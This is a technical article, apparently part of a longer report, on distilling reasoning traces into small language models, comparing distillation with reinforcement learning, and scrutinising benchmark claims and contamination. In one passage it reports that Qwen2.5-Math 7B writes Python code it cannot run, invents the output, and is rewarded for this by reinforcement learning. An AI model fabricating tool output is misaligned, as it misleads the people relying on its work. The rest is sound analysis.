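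The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and to 56.7 with budget forcing, in which the researchers stopped the model from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". Gemini scored 60.0. The selection of questions mattered, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one more correct answer on the 30-question test than the selected 1,000 gave, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

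A week later the group had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions, and the scores improved again. An updated table in *s1* compares the results with those of the 817-example LIMO model and DeepSeek's own student. All four models are based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the table's scores are without budget forcing.

| Model | Training examples | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
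|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 (Gemini) | 92.6 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 (R1) | 94.4 | 60.6 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

On these figures, 1,000 of R1's traces worked about as well as 800,000 examples. But the table lists DeepSeek's student at 58.3 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek measured 72.6, averaging 64 attempts per question. If DeepSeek's figure is right, the larger dataset produced a considerable improvement. None of the four tests covers programming. The starting models also differed, since s1 and LIMO began with a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, whereas DeepSeek began with the base model.

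The AIME 2025 column also suggests that DeepSeek's students were further behind their teacher than the original scores implied. R1 scored 70.0 on these newer problems, 20 points more than the 32B student. DeepSeek had measured a gap of 7 points on AIME 2024.

Stronger models also did more work to produce these small datasets than their size suggests. Gemini wrote traces for all 59,029 questions before the researchers chose 1,000. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. They then had R1, DeepSeek's 32B distilled model and other models try the remaining problems several times, and kept only those that even these models often failed to solve.

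Both groups extended the idea behind the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning, and concluded that fine-tuning merely activated an ability the model already had. Ye and colleagues call this the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which requires that the base model have the relevant knowledge and that the examples show it how to use that knowledge at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result the same way. This inference is reasonable, since the 1,000 traces contain only 4.7 million tokens, far too few to teach a subject like mathematics from scratch. Only 53.6% of the Gemini traces ended in a correct answer, which also suggests that the student learned how to work through problems more than it learned specific solutions. Researchers have since used pass@k to test whether such students can solve problems beyond their base models' abilities.

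### The best teacher was not the strongest model

A thousand examples seem less effective for smaller student models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, June 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. Most of them trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples, changing one step of the recipe at a time. Performance rose strongly with the amount of data, and the OpenThoughts datasets worked better on this smaller model than those of s1.1 and LIMO.

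Most surprisingly, they found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, than from R1, even though R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. The students' average score over all subjects was 44.2 when QwQ wrote the mathematics traces and 41.6 when R1 wrote them. For coding traces, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. R1 was still the better teacher in some respects, as students that learned from its mathematics traces did better on coding tests.

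The experiments do not show why QwQ was the better teacher. It belongs to the same family as the students, so its style may have been easier for them to learn. Small size alone cannot be the reason, because Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus was by far the worst of the three teachers. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 unexpectedly worked less well than R1's.

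DeepSeek had filtered answers for correctness throughout. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing bad answers, but none gave a significant improvement over keeping them all. Choosing good questions helped more, and drawing them from one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16. Having the teacher answer each question 16 times also helped, by enlarging the dataset without new questions.

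The final dataset for OpenThinker3-7B had 1.2 million examples, all from QwQ. The model scored 53.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, and averaged 12.4 points more over 12 tests. Part of this average lead is doubtful, because the OpenThinker3 team measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1. With DeepSeek's figure, OpenThinker3-7B's lead on that test shrinks from 20.5 points to 4.6.

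Later open projects had similar trouble. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that OpenThoughts and Olmo, the leading fully open recipes, struggled to use the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher was often an unexpected, smaller model. If this holds generally, developers may not need access to frontier models to train a good student.

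### When long traces are worth their cost

Reasoning traces also take a lot of computation to generate and train on. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured them at 5 to 20 times the length of ordinary answers and asked whether the same computation would be better used on a larger student. They had a single teacher, an Alibaba model, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of answers.

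Reasoning traces usually gave better results than ordinary answers for students of equal size. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student with traces scored 55.4, slightly more than a 14B student without them. But for the same amount of computation, a larger student trained on ordinary answers usually scored higher than a smaller one trained on traces. A 7B student with ordinary answers did about as well on open-ended mathematics as a 1.5B student with traces, and took less computation to train. Traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, a mixture with 25% to 50% reasoning data provided most of the benefit.

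Training on mathematics traces alone could also damage a small student's other abilities. On open-ended general tasks, the 0.5B student scored 31.8 after training on ordinary mathematics answers and 8.2 after training on mathematics traces. The 14B student's score fell by less than 2 points. The 178,000 general examples in DeepSeek's dataset may have protected its students from this damage, but DeepSeek published the students' scores only in mathematics, science and programming.

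## Whether distilled students solve problems their base models could not

DeepSeek's distilled models scored far higher than the models they started from, yet s1 and LIMO concluded that such training only activates ability a model already has. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether this is true, because a student may have learned to solve new problems or may now reliably solve problems it used to solve once in fifty tries. Researchers distinguish these two cases by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

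### Pass@k and the reasoning boundary

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then all $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. The probability that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts, its pass@256, is $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its accuracy (pass@1) becomes 30 times as high, but its pass@256 hardly changes. Training has made the model much more reliable, which is valuable to users, without enabling it to solve anything new.

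Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another model solves each of the three half the time. The first model has higher accuracy (60% against 50%) but lower average pass@256 (about 85% against practically 100%).

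Researchers do not know $p$, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

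The reasoning boundary is the set of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. This boundary is not sharp, because a language model gives almost any answer a tiny probability. Kim and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show only that the model's success rate on a problem is probably below 1.2%. Any claim about the boundary therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed.

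### Three versions of one model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Their mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The reinforcement-trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

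On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Programming tests showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench from 23.8% to 28.1%, but with 128 attempts the original model solved about 50% of the problems and the trained one 42.8%.

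Yue and colleagues then added distillation to the comparison. They tested the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model, a reinforcement-trained version called Oat-Zero, and DeepSeek's 7B student, a version trained on R1's traces. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. The reinforcement-trained model's curve started above the base model's but fell below it at large k. The researchers concluded that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

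They also ran reinforcement learning themselves on the general 7B model and measured its performance during training. The figures below are for 821 competition problems held out from training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 3 points of accuracy but lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. But in a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on these problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These results better support the claim that reinforcement learning left the boundary roughly where it was than the claim that it always shrinks it.

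### Reasoning patterns or new knowledge

A teacher's traces contain mathematical knowledge as well as reasoning patterns, such as checking a result or trying another approach. In May 2025, Kim and colleagues tried to find out which of these had expanded the range of problems students could solve. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training problems and discarded those it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions per problem. Since the small model could already solve all these problems, they reasoned that the traces would teach it reasoning patterns without new knowledge.

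This "reasoning-only" student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, it beat its base model when each had a few attempts, but the advantage disappeared as the attempts increased. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had the same base model, kept its lead, with a pass@256 of 70.0% (21 problems) compared with the base model's 56.7% (17 problems). The base model solved no more problems with 512 attempts.

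Learning reasoning patterns alone also seemed to make the student worse at the hardest problems. MATH-500 includes 18 problems that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student failed every attempt on 7 of them, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's student and 3 for a reinforcement-trained version of the same base model. The reinforcement-trained model's average accuracy was about 14 points higher than the base model's, but its pass@256 was slightly lower, at 97.0% compared with 97.2%.

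Reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to solve hard problems, and the mechanism is fairly clear. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group fail 72% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Most updates therefore come from easier problems, and those updates can make the rare correct solution to the hard problem even less likely. Fine-tuning on solutions to problems the model can already solve seems to have a similar effect.

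The experiment by Kim and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that distillation expands the capability boundary only when it introduces new knowledge. DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples from a different teacher, while the reasoning-only student had at most 30,000. The researchers also discarded the problems the base model never solved. These were the hardest problems, and they might have taught the student new patterns as well as new facts.

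Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, put those hardest problems back into training. They used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of which already had post-training. For each model, they picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it did not solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and ran the whole procedure three times. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

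Solutions to about 60 problems cannot contain much mathematics, so new mathematical knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The gain may depend more on the traces covering problems the student cannot yet solve. However, Cai and colleagues also chose the reinforcement learning problems by difficulty, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Covering the teacher's answers or settling on one

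*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains the difference between distillation and reinforcement learning in terms of modes, which are the kinds of answer a model gives often. Distillation is mode-covering, meaning it pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher often does. Reinforcement learning is mode-seeking and tends to concentrate on fewer kinds of answer. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is better at raising single-attempt accuracy, while distillation expands the reasoning boundary more efficiently.

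A small invented example shows why. A teacher solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half, and both are correct. Two students have learned from it differently:

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer | Fine-tuning loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Student 2 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.46 | 0.99 |

The loss here treats each method as a single choice, so for the first student it is $-\tfrac12\log 0.4-\tfrac12\log 0.4$. The second student's loss is much worse because it almost never uses a method that the teacher uses half the time. But it earns more reward, since a checker gives the same credit for either method and no extra credit for being able to use both. If the students used the methods at the same rates on a new problem that only method B could solve, the first would almost certainly succeed within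 256 attempts, while the second would have a 23% chance.

The argument also applies when the student sees only the teacher's text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on text sampled from the teacher pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as matching the teacher's full probabilities. The mode-seeking half of the argument is less certain, because the paper's theory assumes a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety, and in practice the model can reinforce only solutions it already finds.

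Javaheri and colleagues compared the methods on eight base models, using the same training questions for both. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself learned through reinforcement learning. These are five of the models, with accuracy averaged over three mathematics tests:

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
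|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |

Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on seven of the eight, but distillation gave higher pass@k at large k on the three with reported curves. Combining the two methods gave the best accuracy on every model where it was tried. This fits the idea that distillation lets a model reach more solutions and reinforcement learning then makes it reach them more reliably.

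The only exception was Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the model Yue and colleagues had used to compare distillation with reinforcement learning. It tends to write Python code that it cannot run and then make up the output. Reinforcement learning encouraged this behavior because it often produces the right answer. The teacher's traces contained no such code, so distillation removed it. Yue and colleagues may therefore have picked a model on which distillation looks unusually good, but the pass@k results on other models suggest their conclusion about the boundary still holds.

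The finding that reinforcement learning gives higher accuracy than distillation also depends on the teacher. In DeepSeek's 32B comparison, which used the much stronger R1 as the teacher, distillation scored 25 points higher than reinforcement learning on AIME.

One would expect on-policy distillation to expand the boundary less, because the teacher can score only solutions that the student already produces, and the usual loss, the reverse KL, is mode-seeking. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports this for students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and test, the student's accuracy after distillation stayed below the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. Problems it had never solved contributed at most an eighth of the gain in accuracy. The boundary clearly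 expanded in two cases. The 4B student went from solving 40% of AIME 2026 problems at least once to solving 70%. A 0.6B student went from 74.5% to 94.5% on problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics questions, as it learned to write its answers down.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@k might therefore reflect luck more than reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved least often and found at least one sound solution for 24. On AIME 2024, they removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess. Among the hardest of the rest, they found sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge.

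Six problems is a small sample, and at least one of the solutions described as sound contains errors. The paper prints a base model's answer to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own four items. The model's method is right, but it adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73, partly by luck.

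The base model also overtook the reinforcement-trained model on programming problems, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Luck is also a poor explanation for the distilled students' lead, because random guessing should favour the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model.

### Longer reinforcement learning

The longest run in Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment was 450 steps on 2,000 problems, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Their model may have overfitted, since its accuracy on the training problems kept rising long after it had levelled off on new ones. Raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 during training also gave a higher pass@128, probably because there were fewer questions on which every attempt failed.

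The full title of Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) states the opposing view, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries in large language models". Cai and colleagues also cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can do this. But ProRL started from DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had already learned from R1. Its result is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the reasoning boundary of a distilled model than of a model trained without a teacher.

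Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning adds more than reliability, even in short runs. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5B base model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on new problems rose by only 0.8 points. When they instead used correct solutions from the reinforcement-trained version, accuracy rose by 11.6 points. The reinforcement-trained model evidently wrote better solutions, although its pass@256 was no higher than the base model's.

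*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that sustained training improved reasoning modestly and formatting much more. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper takes this as a sign that such training lets a model solve essentially no new problems, but the drop would amount to one problem on a test the size of AIME.

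### The student's boundary and the boundary of all models

A student that solves problems its base model could not has expanded its own boundary. It would expand the boundary of all existing models only if it solved a problem that none of them can solve in many attempts. The distillation experiments show only the first kind. DeepSeek kept R1's correct solutions for its reasoning data, so R1 had already solved the problems the students learned from.

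On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 70.0% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, which matches R1's score with one attempt. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* also remained behind their teacher when both had many attempts. Averaged over three tests, the best student solved 88.3% of problems at least once, compared with 95.5% for its teacher.

The student can solve more problems than its base model when given many attempts, which can still reduce costs. If a program can check the answers, many attempts by a cheap model may replace one by an expensive model, provided they cost less in total. Without a checker, a user who samples 256 answers has no reliable way to know which is right.

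A student could in principle go beyond its teacher by combining what it learned from the traces with what it already knew, or through later reinforcement learning. To show this, researchers would have to give the teacher and other leading models as many attempts as the student and find problems that only the student solved. Yue, Kim, Cai and their colleagues instead compared each trained model with the model it was trained from.

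## Small models that outscored DeepSeek-R1 after further reinforcement learning

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, which all scored below R1. Other developers soon did, and some of the resulting models outscored R1 in competition mathematics.

### Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR

Skywork-OR1-32B is a good first example because DeepSeek had disclosed the teacher of the model it was built from. Skywork AI, a Chinese company, further trained that model, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, on mathematics and coding problems. A program rewarded correct answers, and no teacher took part in this stage. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that they collected about 105,000 mathematics problems and had the student attempt each one 16 times. The student never solved 20.7% of them and always solved 42.0%. The researchers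 discarded both groups because the student would have learned nothing from them, and kept the other 37.3%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |

Skywork's model beat R1 on both AIME contests, by one problem or less out of 30 on each, but not on programming. It beat its actual teacher, the unfinished R1 that scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, by more. Reinforcement learning took the student from about a point below that teacher to 8 points above it. Skywork's abstract reports an average improvement of 15.0 points across the three tests, but the scores in its results table imply 9.8.

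Earlier in 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had also applied further reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, producing DeepScaleR. According to its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, they raised the limit on answer length during training to 16,000 tokens and then to 24,000. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8 to 43.1.

Luo and colleagues announced that DeepScaleR had surpassed o1-preview, which they listed at 40.0. Muennighoff and colleagues had listed o1-preview at 44.6, which would put it ahead of DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR was far below R1, and it is useful here mainly as a comparison for a later model that started from the same base.

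### How Weibo trained VibeThinker-1.5B

That later model was VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and released in November 2025. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers usually start reinforcement learning from the wrong fine-tuned model. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and tend to continue with the one that has the highest single-attempt accuracy. Since reinforcement learning builds on solutions the model already finds, the Weibo researchers looked instead for checkpoints with a high pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

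Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on reasoning traces and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. They divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and had a language model write test problems for each. They selected the checkpoint with the highest pass@k in each area, then merged the four checkpoints into one model by averaging their parameters. They write that the merged model did very well on both pass@k and ordinary accuracy, but they give no figures.

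Reinforcement learning came next, on mathematics and then on code. Weibo used the same basic algorithm as DeepSeek, but gave more weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\left(-\lambda\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that were correct, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls as $p$ moves away from 50%. If $\lambda$ is zero, every problem has a weight of 1, as in the standard algorithm.

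At a success rate of 0.5, both logarithms are zero, so the weight is 1 for any $\lambda$. At 0.9, the expression in square brackets is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.368. The weight is then $e^{-0.368}$, or 0.69, with $\lambda = 1$, and 0.23 with $\lambda = 4$. Xu and colleagues do not say which value of $\lambda$ they used.

Training multiplies each attempt's advantage by this weight. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 90% of the time, so the formula also reduces the influence of rare successes on hard problems. This is in tension with the researchers' stated aim of making rare correct solutions more likely. In the standard algorithm, a correct attempt has an advantage of +3 on a problem the model solves 10% of the time and +1 on one it solves 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the success on the harder problem still counts about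 twice as much as the other (2.1 against 1), but with $\lambda = 4$ it counts less (0.7 against 1).

Xu and colleagues report no experiment that leaves out the pass@k selection, the merging or the weighting, so it is hard to tell how much any of them helped. The choice of traces may have mattered more than all three.

### An older frontier model, but perhaps not the teacher

The table compares VibeThinker with R1 and two weaker models of its own size. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is harder than AIME.

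| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base model) | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 31.5 | 19.0 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 80.3 | 74.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | – | 87.5 | 79.4 |

VibeThinker has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the original R1, but it outscored R1 on all three contests after post-training that cost about $7,800. R1 still scored 10 points higher on LiveCodeBench, and VibeThinker was much weaker on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

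These scores do not show that VibeThinker passed its teacher, because Weibo did not name one. Xu and colleagues write only that most of the training data came from public datasets and that they generated the rest. By November 2025 there were much better teachers than the first R1, such as R1's May 2025 update. The last row of the table shows that update's scores, as listed in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If VibeThinker was trained on traces from the update, it was still 13 points behind its teacher on AIME 2025 and 29 points behind on HMMT.

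Frontier models scored higher still. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on recent contests. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 95.0 on AIME 2025 and 88.3 on HMMT. Their results also make one of Weibo's comparisons look less impressive. Weibo reported that VibeThinker beat gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, by 74.4 to 72.1 on AIME 2025. But that was gpt-oss-20b's score at its medium reasoning setting, and MathArena measured 89.2 at the high setting.

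VibeThinker may have moved the cost-capability frontier for competition mathematics, though probably by less than its size suggests. Xu and colleagues estimate that it costs 20 to 70 times less to use than the leading large models. MathArena did not test VibeThinker, but it tested DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which is the same size. That student generated about 20,000 tokens per problem and cost $0.11 per contest, compared with 11,000 tokens and $0.72 for R1.

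### How a student can pass its teacher

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it, but developers seldom train on all of the teacher's output. If they keep only the correct traces, the student learns from examples that are more reliable than the teacher's output as a whole.

Suppose a teacher attempts 100 problems. It solves 40 of them on 90% of its attempts, another 40 on half of its attempts, and the last 20 never, so its accuracy is 56%. A developer samples eight attempts at each problem and keeps the correct ones. The chance that all eight fail is 0.4% for a problem in the second group and practically zero for one in the first, so the developer gets correct traces for about 80 problems. A student that always reproduced those traces would score 80% on the same problems, 24 points higher than its teacher. It would have no traces for the last 20, so filtering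 can at best raise the student's accuracy to the teacher's pass@8, the share of problems the teacher solves at least once in eight attempts. On new problems, a real student would gain much less.

Filtering the traces may be why DeepSeek's large base model slightly outscored its teacher on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on them. But filtering is probably not the main way students outscore their teachers, since Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from it and the s1 model learned a great deal from traces that were often wrong.

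Developers can also combine several teachers. If two teachers each solve 70 of 100 problems and have 55 of those in common, together they solve 85. For the successor model, Xu, Liu and colleagues sampled many traces per problem from "strong teacher models", again without naming them. For new problems they had written whose answers they did not know, they used the teachers' most common answer. Such a vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, as it was for R1-Zero.

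Reinforcement learning removes the dependence on the teacher more completely, because the student can earn reward for solving problems its teacher would get wrong. Skywork's result is direct evidence for this, since the student was still behind its teacher when reinforcement learning began.

In that case, the teacher provided a good starting point. After distillation, DeepSeek's 32B student could solve 79% of Skywork's mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct solutions to reward. VibeThinker's base model, by contrast, scored 0.0 on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning on problems that hard would have had almost nothing to reward until the model had learned to solve some of them through fine-tuning on traces.

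Narrow training may also help. DeepSeek trained R1 for writing, translation and general conversation as well as reasoning, whereas Skywork and Weibo concentrated on subjects where a program can check the answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has limited capacity, so it may benefit from learning fewer things. However, of Skywork's two 7-billion-parameter models, the one specialised in mathematics scored slightly lower on both AIME contests than the one trained for mathematics and code. The two training runs differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against specialisation.

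### Whether the models had seen the problems

A high score means little if the training data included the test problems, a flaw researchers call contamination. This is a particular worry for VibeThinker because its base model belongs to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found evidence that the pretraining text of Qwen2.5 models had included widely used mathematics tests. In one experiment, described by The Decoder, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is larger than VibeThinker's base model, only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It correctly filled in the rest of 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%.

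He et al. found a similar sign in the models they were training. Their problem collection contained incomplete questions, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which gave no numbers to choose from. The models had given the expected answer to some of these at least once in 16 attempts. He et al. suspected that the models had trained on similar examples, or that the answers were easy to guess.

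AIME 2024 is the least trustworthy of the three contests in VibeThinker's results. Balunović and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 scores. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. VibeThinker's half-point lead over R1 on AIME 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it reasons better, and R1's own score may be inflated.

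Xu and colleagues reply that Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests. VibeThinker's lead over R1 is larger on those contests than on AIME 2024, though one would expect it to be smaller if it depended on memorised problems. They add that the base model scored only 6.7 on AIME 2024, which suggests that it had not memorised that contest either.

This is a good defence of the base model, but it does not cover Weibo's own training data. Weibo released VibeThinker about nine months after the 2025 contests, when the problems and solutions were already online. The researchers removed training examples that shared ten consecutive words with a test problem, but this would miss reworded or translated problems. DeepSeek had released the original R1 before either contest, so any leak would have favoured VibeThinker.

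New contests can also reuse old ideas. Balunović and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, mostly easy ones, but of only one HMMT 2025 problem. HMMT is therefore the best of the three tests, and VibeThinker's lead is largest there, at 8.7 points. But MathArena's score for R1, which matches the one in Weibo's comparison, came from only four attempts per problem and has a margin of error of 8.8 points.

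Xu, Liu and colleagues list AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 scores for eight small reasoning models, not including VibeThinker-1.5B. All eight came out before the 2026 contest, so they could not have trained on its problems. Six scored higher in 2026 than in 2025, and the average rose by about a point. If the two contests were similarly difficult, most of these models did not rely on memorised answers to the 2025 problems.

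Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its problems, for example by using test scores to choose between versions. Skywork tracked AIME scores throughout training and released its 32B model from step 1,000 of 1,130. If it chose that step because of the AIME scores, its reported result would be slightly too high, which matters because its lead over R1 was small.

### Independent re-tests

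Small models trained by reinforcement learning have a poor record when outsiders test them again. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested several that other groups had built on DeepSeek's 1.5B student. These are the AIME 2024 scores of four of them:

| Model | Developers' score | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 |
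| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 |

DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were still significantly better than the student model they started from, but OpenRS3 was not. The models trained with reinforcement learning also did much worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Scores dropped less for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. VibeThinker's reported scores do not show the same pattern. It scored 6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while R1 scored 10 points lower and DeepScaleR 12.

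Some of the differences between reported and re-tested scores come from chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of a single model on AIME 2024 that scored between 46.7 and 70.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 30 runs. Luo and colleagues averaged 16 for DeepScaleR, while Skywork averaged 32 and Weibo 64, so sampling luck should have had little effect on Skywork's and Weibo's scores. Differences in prompts, settings and even hardware can still change a score by several points, and Weibo took its competitors' scores from other reports instead of running those models itself.

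Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test of VibeThinker-1.5B, although Weibo has released the model for download. If its score dropped in a re-test by as much as DeepScaleR's did, it would get about 68 on AIME 2025. That would be slightly below R1 but more than twice the score Weibo lists for DeepScaleR, which started from the same base model.

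## VibeThinker-3B and the gap between reasoning and factual knowledge

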